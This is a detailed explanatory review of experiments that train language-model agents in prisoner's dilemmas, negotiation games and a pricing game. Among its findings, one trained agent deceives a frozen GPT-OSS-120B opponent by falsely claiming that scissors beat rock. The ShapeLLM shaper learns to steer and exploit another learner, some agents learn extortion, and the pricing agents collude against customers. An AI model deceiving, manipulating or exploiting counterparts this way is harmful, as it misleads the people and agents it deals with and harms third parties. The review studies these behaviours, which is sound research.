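This example uses invented advantages and the prisoner's dilemma settings of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In round 3, cooperating gives the agent an advantage of −1 and the opponent an advantage of 3, and defecting does the reverse. If the agent's advantage was 2 in both earlier rounds, the part in brackets is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2, or 3.42, and the added term for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 3.42, or about 4.6. If the agent's advantage was −2 in both earlier rounds, the added term is about −4.6.

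| Move in round 3 | Weight in ordinary training | Weight after past gains | Weight after past losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +3.6 | −5.6 |
| Defect | +1 | −3.6 | +5.6 |

Ordinary training favours defection regardless of what happened before. With the added term, it favours cooperation after gains and defection after losses, much like tit-for-tat. When Duque and colleagues trained small networks this way on 16-round games, the networks learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

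The right value of β depends on the size of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff doubles the agent's own advantage but quadruples the added term, because that term multiplies two advantages. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably prevented defection in each game. When β was too large, agents could increase the added term by making their own advantages negative, which means doing worse than expected.

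Unlike the deontological penalty, the method requires no moral rule. It does require the opponent's payoffs during training, though a finished Advantage Alignment agent plays without seeing them. These payoffs are easy to obtain when both players are versions of the same model, but would be harder to obtain if two companies trained their agents separately. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn an update rule that, once finished, needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it observes. They tested the rule on very small agents, not language models.

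### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Piche and colleagues applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model with about 7 billion parameters. In half of the training games, the opponent was an earlier version of the agent. The agents averaged 2.96 points a round, close to the 3 points for constant mutual cooperation. The added term was responsible for most of this cooperation. When the researchers removed it but kept the older opponents, every run ended in mutual defection, with 1 point a round. Removing the older opponents instead lowered the average only slightly, to 2.84.

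The trained agents also cooperated with an opponent that always cooperates. Against one that always defects, they cooperated in the first round and then defected. Over ten rounds, this earned them an average of 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point they would have earned by always defecting. The agents did not find the best response to every opponent, since a selfish player that knew its opponent always cooperates would defect and earn 5 points a round.

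In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents were less considerate and less consistent. They earned 41.6 points each against each other, and 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, which earned 37.1. Against defectors, they earned 26.2 and the defectors earned 30.0. Their opponents thus earned less by defecting than by cooperating.

Piche and colleagues report that two of eight runs settled into defection, but their description of the training curves suggests that this happened in Trust-and-Split and in a similar game without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, they describe one unstable run. If the average of 2.96 includes that run, the run can't have ended in steady mutual defection, because that would have lowered the average across eight runs to 2.75 or less.

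Technical problems partly explain the poor runs. The probabilities the software computed during training stopped matching those it had used to generate the moves, and the models began to break the answer format. The method also cannot lead agents out of mutual defection. Duque and colleagues proved that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, and two players who always defect are at one.

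The method also failed when Piche and colleagues trained a model from a second family, Olmo3 7B Instruct, on Trust-and-Split with the prompt and settings they had chosen for Qwen. After about 400 training steps, the outputs became increasingly random and malformed in all three runs. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work on it. But Advantage Alignment has produced cooperation in only one model family, whereas naive training led to defection in three.

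In the prisoner's dilemma, a prompt may be enough without training. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to cooperate first and then copy the other agent's last move, and it played close to tit-for-tat. Similar prompts for the two negotiation games did not produce robust cooperation, even though they explained what counts as cooperating. The comparison slightly favors prompting, because the prompt supplied a strategy that the trained agents had to discover from the payoffs.

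### What new agents learn against a fixed opponent

An agent that does well against fixed strategies may still have a weakness that a learning opponent can find. Piche and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by freezing one player and training a new agent to maximize its own payoff against that player.

They began with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. In Trust-and-Split, the new Qwen agent started to exploit it after about 50 training steps. In one method, the agent claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it appeared to have the winning hand. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, gave a similar result.

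When the frozen player was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, on average over eight runs. It had the same selfish reward that had led to defection when both players were learning, but the frozen agent retaliated consistently, so defecting stayed unprofitable throughout training.

This supports the view that selfish agents can learn to cooperate with a reciprocating opponent if training credits moves with later payoffs. It doesn't fully settle the question for the prisoner's dilemma, because the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B suggests that this test also used Trust-and-Split.

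### Steering an opponent's learning

An agent can also take advantage of its opponent's learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues developed ShapeLLM, a method in which one agent, the shaper, updates less often than its opponent and so can learn how its own play changes the opponent over time.

They divided training into trials of five episodes, with 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. The opponent was an ordinary selfish learner that updated after every episode and saw only the last pair of moves. The shaper updated once per trial, using its total payoff over all 100 rounds. Its prompt also listed how often each of the four outcomes had occurred so far in the trial, so it could indirectly observe changes in the opponent. Both agents were copies of Gemma2-2b-it, and the payoffs were 3, 0, 4 and 1.

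After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10, over five seeds. Payoffs this unequal are possible only if the shaper defected against a cooperating opponent in at least 96 per cent of the rounds with legal moves. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero.

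An opponent that responded sensibly would not accept this, because it could earn at least 1 point a round by always defecting. If it earns that much, the shaper can earn at most 3.67 a round. The shaper must therefore have exploited a flaw in how the opponent learned. The flaw may be that an agent which almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it has few chances to discover that defecting now earns more points. The slow final decline in the shaper's cooperation fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

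The shaper's extra information can't explain the result by itself. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, the two players still ended up with 1 point each. This is only a partial check, because the learner's count restarted each episode, whereas the shaper's continued through the trial.

Shaping also worked against opponents with different starting tendencies. When the payoffs were laid out as a table, the effect was weaker but still clear, with the shaper scoring 3.50 points to its opponent's 0.53. But the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, partly because the default settings gave very different outcomes across seeds. The close agreement between the published runs is therefore weak evidence of how reliably shaping would work without such tuning.

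The same method can produce cooperation when the shaper's payoffs favor it. In a modified game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and changed no other payoff. The opponent still earned one point more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, and two ordinary learners still ended in mutual defection. With a shaper, all runs reached mutual cooperation. The shaper averaged 5.88 points and its opponent 2.86.

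Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. That moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects, the same weakness that the unconditional cooperators had in Trust-and-Split. The 6-point reward avoids this problem because the shaper gains nothing from cooperating with a defector.

### The same reward with different opponents

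The table compares these training regimes with the selfish agents of Tennant and colleagues. In the first, second, fifth and sixth rows, each agent's reward is only its own payoff, yet the outcomes include defection, cooperation and exploitation.

| What is rewarded | Span | Opponent in training | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Probably one round | Tit-for-tat | Defection |
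| Own payoff | Ten or 20 rounds | Another ordinary learner | Defection |
| Both players' payoffs | Ten rounds | Another learner with the same reward | Cooperation, even with defectors |
| Own payoff, with the Advantage Alignment term | Ten rounds | Its current and earlier versions | Cooperation with cooperators, defection against defectors |
| Own payoff | Whole game | Frozen Advantage Alignment agent | Cooperation |
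| Own payoff | 100 rounds in five episodes | Learner that updates after each episode | Exploitation |
| Own payoff, with 6 points for mutual cooperation | 100 rounds in five episodes | Learner that updates after each episode | Mutual cooperation |

Advantage Alignment and ShapeLLM both consider how an opponent responds to incentives, but Advantage Alignment produced reciprocity and ShapeLLM produced exploitation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, offer an explanation that builds on earlier work. An agent that can steer an ordinary learner does best by extorting it, which means making it cooperate while taking the larger share. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and neither can exploit the other for long. This would account for the different results, because ShapeLLM's shaper faced an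 ordinary learner, while Advantage Alignment agents faced versions of themselves. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not pair two shapers, which would have tested the explanation on language models.

Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks from scratch on 100-round games. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The networks learned to cooperate with each other, although each had only ordinary training on its own payoffs. They ended in mutual defection if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the networks which opponent they faced.

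A network that doesn't know its opponent has to work out the opponent's strategy from its moves and adapt during the game, which allows another learner to steer it. In a separate test, Weis and colleagues froze a network that adapted in this way and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned extortion. When two extortionate networks then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate, although with one of the two training algorithms, some pairs later returned to defection.

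A varied set of opponents might therefore make language models cooperate without any change to the reward. Piche and colleagues used stored opponents, but every run without the Advantage Alignment term ended in defection. Those opponents were all earlier versions of a single agent, however, and probably played too similarly for the agent in training to need to work out which one it was facing.

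## Training on examples of calculated choices

In reward training, an agent finds good moves by trial and error. Researchers can instead decide what the agent should value, calculate the best choice for many sets of payoffs, and fine-tune a model on the worked answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* to make a selfish and a moral version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, is more capable than the small models in the reward experiments but far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

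### The two preferences

The selfish agent maximises its own expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other player. The moral agent also considers what it would earn if the other player acted as it does. Economists call an agent with this preference *homo moralis*. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues write the moral agent's utility as:

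u = (1 − κ) × Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) × π(ζ) + κ × Σ η(x, x, ζ) × π(ζ)

- x is the agent's strategy, and ŷ is its beliefs about the other player's choices.
- ζ is one possible sequence of moves, and π(ζ) is the agent's own payoff from it. Each sum runs over all possible sequences.
- η is the probability of that sequence. The first sum uses the agent's beliefs about the other player, and the second assumes that the other player uses the agent's own strategy.
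- κ (kappa) is the weight on the second sum. At zero, the agent is purely selfish.

With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, such an agent cooperates in a single simultaneous round when κ exceeds one third. In the first sum, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the second, cooperating earns 2 points more, because players who act alike get 3 points each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting. The overall advantage of cooperating is therefore 2κ − (1 − κ), or 3κ − 1. Lu and colleagues trained their moral agent with κ at 0.5, which makes cooperating better by half a point, even against a player who is certain to defect.

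The threshold depends on the payoffs. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, show that two players with this preference can cooperate in equilibrium when κ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. If defecting alone earns 5 points instead of 4, the threshold is 0.5, and an agent with κ at 0.5 is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the other player cooperates.

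An altruist, who puts some weight on the other player's payoff, has the same one-third threshold with the 3, 0, 4, 1 matrix, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3. A single simultaneous round with these payoffs therefore can't distinguish a moral agent from an altruistic one.

Alger and Weibull also analyse repeated games in which both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. With the same matrix, two players with a κ of 0.2 can sustain cooperation if the next round counts at least one sixth as much as the current one, compared with one third for selfish players. But Alger and Weibull find that moral preferences can make cooperation harder to sustain in a repeated game about sharing goods. Moral players do less badly than selfish ones when cooperation breaks down, so the threat of a breakdown deters them less.

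### From the formula to training examples

Lu and colleagues trained on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The game lasts one round, and the agent is equally likely to have either role. It therefore makes three decisions in advance: whether to cooperate as first mover, after the other player has cooperated, and after the other player has defected.

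To calculate the best answers, the researchers had to specify the agent's beliefs about how other players act. They used the average guesses of 112 people in an earlier experiment: 33 per cent of first movers cooperate, 28 per cent of second movers cooperate after the first mover cooperates, and 11 per cent cooperate after the first mover defects. The table shows the method applied to the 3, 0, 4, 1 matrix for three of the eight possible strategies.

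| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both players use it | Moral utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect at all three points | 1.66 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Cooperate first, defect as second mover | 1.42 | 2 | 1.71 |
| Cooperate first, copy as second mover | 1.25 | 3 | 2.13 |

The selfish agent should defect throughout, and the moral agent should cooperate when it moves first and copy the other player's move when it moves second. With other payoffs, a selfish first mover should also cooperate, because people cooperate more often after cooperation than after defection. In one training example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. A first mover can expect 47.16 points from cooperating and 43.72 from defecting. The correct answer for the selfish agent is therefore to cooperate when it moves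 first and defect when it moves second, whether the other player cooperated or defected.

Each agent had 400 training examples, all with different payoffs between 0 and 100. Each example contained a general instruction, a description of the game with neutral labels such as LEFT and RIGHT, and an answer with the full calculation. In 80 per cent of the examples, the researchers chose payoffs for which the best strategy differed from that of altruists and other alternative types. The payoffs in the rest were random.

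The prompt describes the other player as strategic, but the worked answers assume an average human. The printed template for the moral agent also has an algebraic error in its rule for cooperating after the other player defects. An agent that cooperates first and follows the rule as printed would often cooperate after a defection too. The trained agent rarely did so, which suggests that the researchers calculated the final answers correctly.

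### What the agents chose and believed

Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six payoff sets, with 50 sessions each. They also asked each model to guess how often other players would cooperate at each point. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over the six sets. The two prompted versions are GPT-4o without game training, one instructed to be self-interested and one instructed to consider what would happen if the other player acted the same way.

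| Player | Cooperates first | After cooperation | After defection | Guess: first | Guess: after cooperation | Guess: after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 | 33 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 97 | 98 | 2 | 53 | 67 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, selfish prompt | 66 | 100 | 34 | 46 | 66 | 39 |
| GPT-4o, moral prompt | 99 | 99 | 0 | 57 | 68 | 31 |
| Selfish agent | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
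| Moral agent | 98 | 89 | 6 | 85 | 80 | 17 |

The clearest effect of training is on the selfish agent's second move. Once the other player has cooperated, defecting always gives a higher payoff, whatever the agent believes about other people. GPT-4o with the selfish prompt still cooperated almost every time, whereas the trained selfish agent never did. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost always defected at all three points without this training.

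Training changed the moral agent's choices much less, because untuned GPT-4o already cooperated first and then copied the other player's move. That behaviour depended on the prompt's wording. Untuned GPT-4o cooperated 2 per cent of the time after the other player defected under the researchers' refined prompt, but 95 per cent of the time with the original instructions from the human experiment. Raising the value of a point from 50 cents to 50 or 5,000 dollars made little difference.

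The selfish agent's first move doesn't match its beliefs. In the first payoff set, each player got 45 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 90 and the other player 10. The agent estimated that 50 per cent of second movers would cooperate if the first mover cooperated, and 47 per cent if the first mover defected. By these estimates, it could expect 27.5 points from cooperating first and about 50 from defecting, but it cooperated. The same mismatch occurs in all six sets. The beliefs built into its training favour cooperating first in only one set, so they don't justify the choice either.

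Lu and colleagues suggest that their choice of examples caused this. To distinguish the selfish agent from other types, they had included many payoff sets for which a selfish player should cooperate first. The agent may have learned the most common answer instead of the calculation. The test prompt made this harder to notice because it used the same labels as the training and asked for a row of numbers but not for reasoning.

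The moral agent responded more to the payoffs, though not always as the formula requires. In five of the six sets, it cooperated first and then copied the other player's move, even though in one of these, with payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, defecting in response to cooperation has a slightly higher moral utility. In the sixth set, which gave 45 points for mutual cooperation, the agent responded to cooperation with cooperation only 32 per cent of the time. This change makes sense because one-sided defection gives the two players 100 points in total, more than the 90 from mutual cooperation, so an agent that is equally likely to have either role does better on average if one player exploits the other.

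A further test supports this explanation. Lu and colleagues repeated the evaluation without cues about the agent's identity. In the same payoff set, the moral agent always defected first, defected after cooperation and cooperated after defection, which is the strategy with the highest moral utility. Removing the cues cut the agent's cooperation as first mover in this set from 90 per cent to zero, although Lu and colleagues conclude that the cues had little effect.

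### The preferences estimated from the choices

The researchers then estimated the preferences that best explain each model's choices. Their statistical model has three preference parameters, which are envy (a dislike of earning less than the other player), guilt (a dislike of earning more) and κ. A fourth parameter, noise, works like temperature in sampling. The higher it is, the less closely choices follow the preferences. The estimates also use choices from two games that were not in the training data. In the trust game, one player can entrust money to another, who may return some of it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it.

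| Parameter | People | GPT-4o, untuned | Selfish agent | Selfish target | Moral agent | Moral target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 7.19 | 1.77 | 4.53 | none set | 2.41 | none set |

The moral agent's κ came close to its target, but the agent kept most of the original model's guilt. The selfish agent lost much of its guilt, but its κ moved away from zero. Lu and colleagues note that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act much as it does, and that the training set was small.

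A simpler reason for the selfish agent's remaining guilt is that it often didn't act selfishly in the two other games. It returned money in the trust game 55 per cent of the time, although keeping it always earned more. In the most unequal ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points and got 10 instead. The standard errors for these estimates are small, but they come from resampling the test sessions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the agents again.

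### The repeated pricing game

The only repeated game in the study has two sellers who set prices simultaneously in each of 300 rounds. Each unit costs 1 dollar to make, and a seller who undercuts the other takes some of its customers. The single-round Nash equilibrium is a price of about 1.47 dollars, and the sellers' combined profit is highest at the monopoly price of about 1.93 dollars.

If each seller can choose only between these two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Under the study's demand formula, each earns about $34 if both charge the monopoly price and about $22 if both charge the lower one. If only one charges the lower price, it earns about $37 and the other about $12. Cooperation between the sellers here is collusion at their customers' expense.

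Every prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit and included the agent's own notes and the prices and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds. The collusive prompt warned against actions that undermine profitability but did not mention collusion. The competitive prompt encouraged risky experiments and stated that lowering the price usually increases the number of units sold. The table gives average prices in dollars over the last 20 rounds.

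| Agent and opponent | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o against itself | 1.838 | 1.528 | 0.310 |
| Selfish agent against itself | 1.726 | 1.475 | 0.252 |
| Moral agent against itself | 1.639 | 1.436 | 0.203 |
| Selfish agent against moral agent | 1.656 | 1.483 | 0.173 |
| Moral agent against selfish agent | 1.683 | 1.490 | 0.193 |

When each model played a copy of itself, the moral agent's price moved least between the prompts. In the mixed pair, the selfish agent's price moved least. With at most three runs per condition, these small differences could easily be due to chance. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, an undated later note by three of the same researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), also describes two selfish agents as settling at the monopoly price, which doesn't match the averages above.

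The moral agents' low prices are harder to explain than Lu and colleagues suggest. They consider prices below the competitive level consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. But the formula includes only the agent's own payoff, and customers are not players in the game, so a seller who imagines its rival charging the same price has a reason to charge more. With the study's demand function, the formula implies that two sellers with κ at 0.5 would charge about 1.71 dollars in a single-round equilibrium, compared with 1.47 for selfish sellers. Yet the trained moral agent charged less than the selfish one under both prompts, so it did not apply its training formula to profits. It may have learned a general association between morality and fair prices, or simply a different habit of setting prices.

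Lu and colleagues also tested their models on dilemmas about self-driving cars and on standard safety tests. In the safety tests, tuning raised a score for resisting attempts to bypass safeguards from 0.22 to 0.84. Chen and colleagues say much work remains to establish how far the trained preferences carry over to new settings.

### Calculated answers compared with rewards

Worked answers can teach an agent what to do in situations it would rarely reach by itself. Each of the 400 examples gives a response to both cooperation and defection, even if the agent would soon face only defection in its own play. The examples also vary the payoffs, whereas Tennant and colleagues trained their main agents on a single matrix. An agent could therefore learn how its choice should depend on the payoffs, but it may not, since the selfish agent always made the same first move.

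The disadvantage is that the agent doesn't learn from an opponent's replies. Lu and colleagues gave it the same beliefs in every example, whatever the payoffs, and no example included a history of earlier rounds. To calculate the answers for a repeated game, the researchers would first have to specify an opponent. Those answers could be wrong for other opponents, and an opponent that is still learning might change before the agent could use them.

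Lu and colleagues did not test either agent on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When it moves second, the moral agent usually copies the other player, much like tit-for-tat. But in their game, the second mover has already seen the other player's move, and the game ends after its reply. In the repeated game, both players choose at the same time and have to consider later rounds, so the same agent might play quite differently.

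Examples taken from whole games could include the opponent's replies. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes two ways to train a model on its attempts at tasks with several rounds. One trains the model to imitate only its winning attempts. The other pairs winning attempts with losing ones and makes the winning moves more probable relative to the losing moves. If researchers ranked ten-round games against tit-for-tat by the agent's total payoff, steady cooperation would earn 30 points and steady defection 13, so both methods would favour cooperation. The model would still need to produce some cooperative games first, or the researchers would have to write them.

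## What trained agents do when payoffs are left out or only the game is named

Tennant and colleagues tested their trained agents on prompts that presented the payoffs differently from the training prompt, left them out, or did not describe a game at all. In these tests, action3 stood for cooperating and action4 for defecting, while training had used action1 and action2. An agent that has learned a goal, such as a high combined payoff, should pursue it whenever the prompt contains enough information, but one that has only learned to produce a certain action label after a certain prompt layout probably won't.

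### Four descriptions of the dilemma

The table prompt is the training prompt with the new labels. The sentence prompt gives the same payoffs in four sentences and replaces the other agent with a friend. The flat-cleaning prompt is payoff-free, meaning that it gives no numerical payoffs. It describes a situation in which the agent shares a flat with a friend and can either clean it or wait for the friend to do so. The name-only prompt mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma and includes an instruction to assume its "traditional payoffs".

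The prompts also differ in other ways:

| | Table | Sentences | Flat-cleaning story | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Numbers | The same numbers | Outcomes in words | "Traditional payoffs" |
| Other player | Another agent | A friend | A friend and flatmate | Another agent |
| Last moves | Both, with points earned | Both, with points earned | Both | None |
| Stated goal | Highest possible score | Highest possible score | None | Highest possible score |
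| Clue to which label means cooperating | The payoffs | The payoffs | A description of each action | None |

The agents made very similar choices with the table and the sentences. With the flat-cleaning story and the name-only prompt, their choices were closer to random. Agents trained on the game reward still leaned towards defection, and those trained on the deontological or utilitarian reward still leaned towards cooperation. Tennant and colleagues plotted the rates but did not state them, so the size of these leanings is uncertain. An average close to one half could also come from agents that each chose consistently but differed from one another.

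The agents behaved similarly with the table and with the sentences, so they did not depend on the table itself. Calling the other player a friend instead of an agent also made little difference, although GPT-4 cooperated far more in Lorè and Heydari's friendship story than in their business story. The payoffs may have affected the trained agents more than the relationship did, or Gemma2-2b-it, the small model underlying the agents, may never have responded much to words like "friend".

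The other two results are harder to interpret. Tennant and colleagues link the more random choices to the missing payoff structure, but the flat-cleaning story also leaves out the request for a high score, and the name-only prompt leaves out the history and any explanation of the labels. Any of these differences could have changed the agents' play.

### The name-only prompt does not explain the labels

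Nothing in the name-only prompt connects action3 with cooperating or action4 with defecting. Even an agent that knows the game and has a preference for defecting can only guess which label to give, and would be right half the time. So random choices with this prompt are not evidence that an agent has lost that preference or its knowledge of the game.

The missing payoffs matter much less. In the common version with 5 points for defecting alone, defecting still earns a selfish agent more in a single round, and cooperating raises the two players' total. Defecting against an opponent that cooperated last time gains at most 2 points, less than the 3-point deontological penalty. All four rewards therefore favour the same play as in training. An agent that recalled the usual payoffs could identify the move its reward favours, but not the label for that move.

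The prompt also omits the opponent's previous move, which the deontological agents' rule depends on. Without that move, the rule gives no basis for choosing between the two actions, even if the agents interpret the labels correctly.

The agents' leanings must therefore come from associations with the labels. Tennant and colleagues randomised the order of the labels in the text, so a habit of choosing whichever label comes first would not favour action3 or action4 on average. But action3 still has the lower number, and in training the lower number meant cooperating and the higher number meant defecting. An agent that applied this pattern to the new labels would choose action3 after moral training and action4 after selfish training.

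An agent could also guess that action3 means cooperating because descriptions of the game usually list cooperation first. This guess would be sensible, but it would not show that the agent had worked out the incentives from the name of the game.

The published chart groups the answers to each prompt by the opponent's last move. The name-only prompt didn't show the agent that move, so any difference between its two groups of answers is due to chance.

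### The flat-cleaning story could describe four games

The flat-cleaning story explains its labels but leaves the incentives unclear. In their conference slides, Tennant and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, greed (the wish to gain by defecting against a cooperator) and fear (the wish to avoid cooperating alone). A story describes a prisoner's dilemma only if both motives are present.

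Greed is present only if a player would rather do nothing while the friend cleans than clean together. In the story, the first outcome means doing nothing and enjoying a clean flat, while the second takes less time and effort and produces the cleanest flat. Most people would probably prefer to do nothing, but someone who cares a lot about cleanliness might not.

For fear to be present, a player must prefer a dirty flat to cleaning alone. The story mentions only that cleaning alone takes more effort and that a flat nobody cleans stays dirty. Many people would rather spend an evening cleaning than live in a dirty flat. The two unclear rankings allow four different games:

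| | Prefers a dirty flat to cleaning alone | Prefers cleaning alone to a dirty flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefers doing nothing while the friend cleans to cleaning together** | Prisoner's dilemma: wait | Chicken: do the opposite of the friend |
| **Prefers cleaning together to doing nothing while the friend cleans** | Stag hunt: do the same as the friend | Harmony game: clean |

Each cell gives a selfish player's best choice in a single round. If the story is a game of chicken, a selfish player should clean whenever it expects the friend to wait, so a selfish agent that sometimes cleans may not be making a mistake.

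The utilitarian agents have a clearer choice. Cleaning is best for the two players together if a clean flat is worth one person's effort and the players gain more in total by sharing the work than by leaving it to one of them. Neither assumption is stated in the story, but both are plausible.

The deontological agents don't need a ranking to follow their rule. It requires them to clean if the friend cleaned last time, and they can see in the prompt whether that happened. If they often waited after the friend had cleaned, they broke the rule, and the unclear payoffs would not justify that. But the rule allows either choice after the friend waited, so their overall play could become more random without any violations. The written results do not give their cleaning rate after the friend cleaned, which we would need to tell these possibilities apart.

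The printed prompt also misspells the label for cleaning as "sction3" instead of "action3" when it introduces the two actions. Later sentences use the correct label and make its meaning clear, so the mistake probably had little effect, but it could have made a small model slightly less reliable.

### The untuned model and instructions to be moral

Untuned Gemma2-2b-it so rarely gave a legal answer to the table prompt that the prompt provided no baseline for the effect of training. The model gave legal answers more often with the flat-cleaning story. Tennant and colleagues suggest this is because it had seen similar everyday examples in textbooks during its general training.

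Comparing the trained agents with the untuned model on the flat-cleaning story could therefore help show whether training caused the leanings. If the untuned model already tends to choose cleaning, the same tendency in the deontological and utilitarian agents may have nothing to do with their rewards. If it chooses at random or prefers to wait, their training is a more likely cause. Tennant and colleagues discuss how often the untuned model gave legal answers to this prompt, but not which action it preferred.

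They also tested whether an instruction could replace moral training. One version of the table prompt began by describing the model as a deontological person who treats others kindly if they were kind before. Another described it as a utilitarian person who wants the greatest happiness for the greatest number and maximises the sum of all players' payoffs. With either instruction, the model gave too few legal answers to show any effect on cooperation.

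Even if the answers had been legal, the test would have been hard to interpret. Both prompts ended by asking which action would achieve the highest possible score, which conflicts with the instruction to care about the other player. The trained agents had faced a similar conflict, but they had learned from thousands of rewarded rounds which goal to pursue. An untuned model would have had to resolve the conflict from the text alone.

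Researchers could repair the comparison without further training. They could add the moral instructions to the flat-cleaning story, where the untuned model answers more reliably, or compare the probabilities of the two labels instead of relying on written answers.

### Prompts with no game content

To find out whether the agents had become too attached to the labels, Tennant and colleagues used three prompts with no payoffs and no description of what the actions do:

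- The action-only prompt just instructs the agent to choose action3 or action4.
- The action-and-game prompt adds that the agent is playing a game with another agent.
- The action-game-and-state prompt also gives the other agent's last move, such as action3.

An answer counted as action3 or action4 only if it matched the label exactly. Everything else, including requests for more information and labels surrounded by other text, counted as "other".

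With the action-only prompt, agents trained on the deontological reward, the utilitarian reward, or the game reward followed by the deontological one mostly gave answers other than the two action labels. Agents trained on the game-plus-deontological reward, or on the game reward followed by the utilitarian one, favoured one of the two labels. In the text, Tennant and colleagues list the agents trained only on the game reward in both groups. One of these listings is probably a mistake, because they present the groups as opposites. Both could still be correct if these agents' other answers were so varied that one label was the most common single answer.

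They describe the agents that favoured a label as more consequentialist, because their rewards depended on the game's payoffs. This explanation doesn't fit the utilitarian agents, whose reward also depended on the payoffs but who mostly gave other answers.

Mentioning a game had a large effect. With the action-and-game prompt, most types of agent gave one of the two labels more than 80 per cent of the time, and the rate rose slightly when the prompt included the other agent's last move. The agents had therefore learned to give bare labels in response to text that resembles their training prompt, even without payoffs. The penalty for illegal answers was partly meant to achieve this.

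The agents' choices between the labels also resembled those in training. The deontological agents, for example, were very likely to choose the lower-numbered label. Tennant and colleagues consider three explanations:

- The values from training may have spread to anything presented as a game.
- The agents may have treated action3 as cooperation because it comes before action4, as action1 comes before action2.
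- They may simply have learned to choose the lower number.

The spread of values can't explain the choices by itself, because these prompts don't say what either action does. An agent that wants to cooperate must first assume that action3 means cooperating, which is the second explanation. So either the agents attached a moral meaning to the order of the numbers, or they learned to prefer a number that had no moral meaning, and their answers to these prompts can't show which.

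These prompts are a useful comparison for the name-only prompt, which doesn't explain the labels either. If an agent chooses action3 equally often whether or not the prompt names the prisoner's dilemma, the name probably has little effect on its choice. But the name-only prompt also includes a request for the highest score, so a clean comparison would include that request in both prompts.

### Copying a move or preferring a label

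The action-game-and-state prompt can show whether an agent responds to the other player's last move. Tennant and colleagues defined reciprocity as matching that move. They found that agents reciprocated cooperation more often than chance after training on the deontological reward, the utilitarian reward, or the game reward followed by the utilitarian one. Agents reciprocated defection more often than chance after training on the game reward, the game-plus-deontological reward, or the game reward followed by the deontological one.

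However, an agent can pass either test while ignoring the other player. The table shows how four imaginary agents would answer if the other player's last move was action3 half the time. Each figure is a percentage of all answers.

| Agent | action3 after action3 | action4 after action3 | action3 after action4 | action4 after action4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
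| Always chooses action3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Always chooses action4 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Copies the last move | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

An agent that always chooses action3 seems to reciprocate cooperation at twice the chance rate, and one that always chooses action4 seems to reciprocate defection at the same rate. A better measure is how much more often an agent chooses action3 after its opponent chose action3 than after its opponent chose action4. This difference is zero for both of these agents and 100 percentage points for an agent that always copies its opponent's last move.

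The selfish agents' choices look more like a preference for action4 than like copying. The agents chose action4 more often than chance after either move, whereas copying would have made it rare after action3. A learned preference for the higher number is a simpler explanation than the one Tennant and colleagues give. They interpret the frequent choice of action4 after action3 as a sign that the motive to exploit a cooperator had spread beyond the game, but nobody gains or loses anything in this prompt, so there is nothing to exploit.

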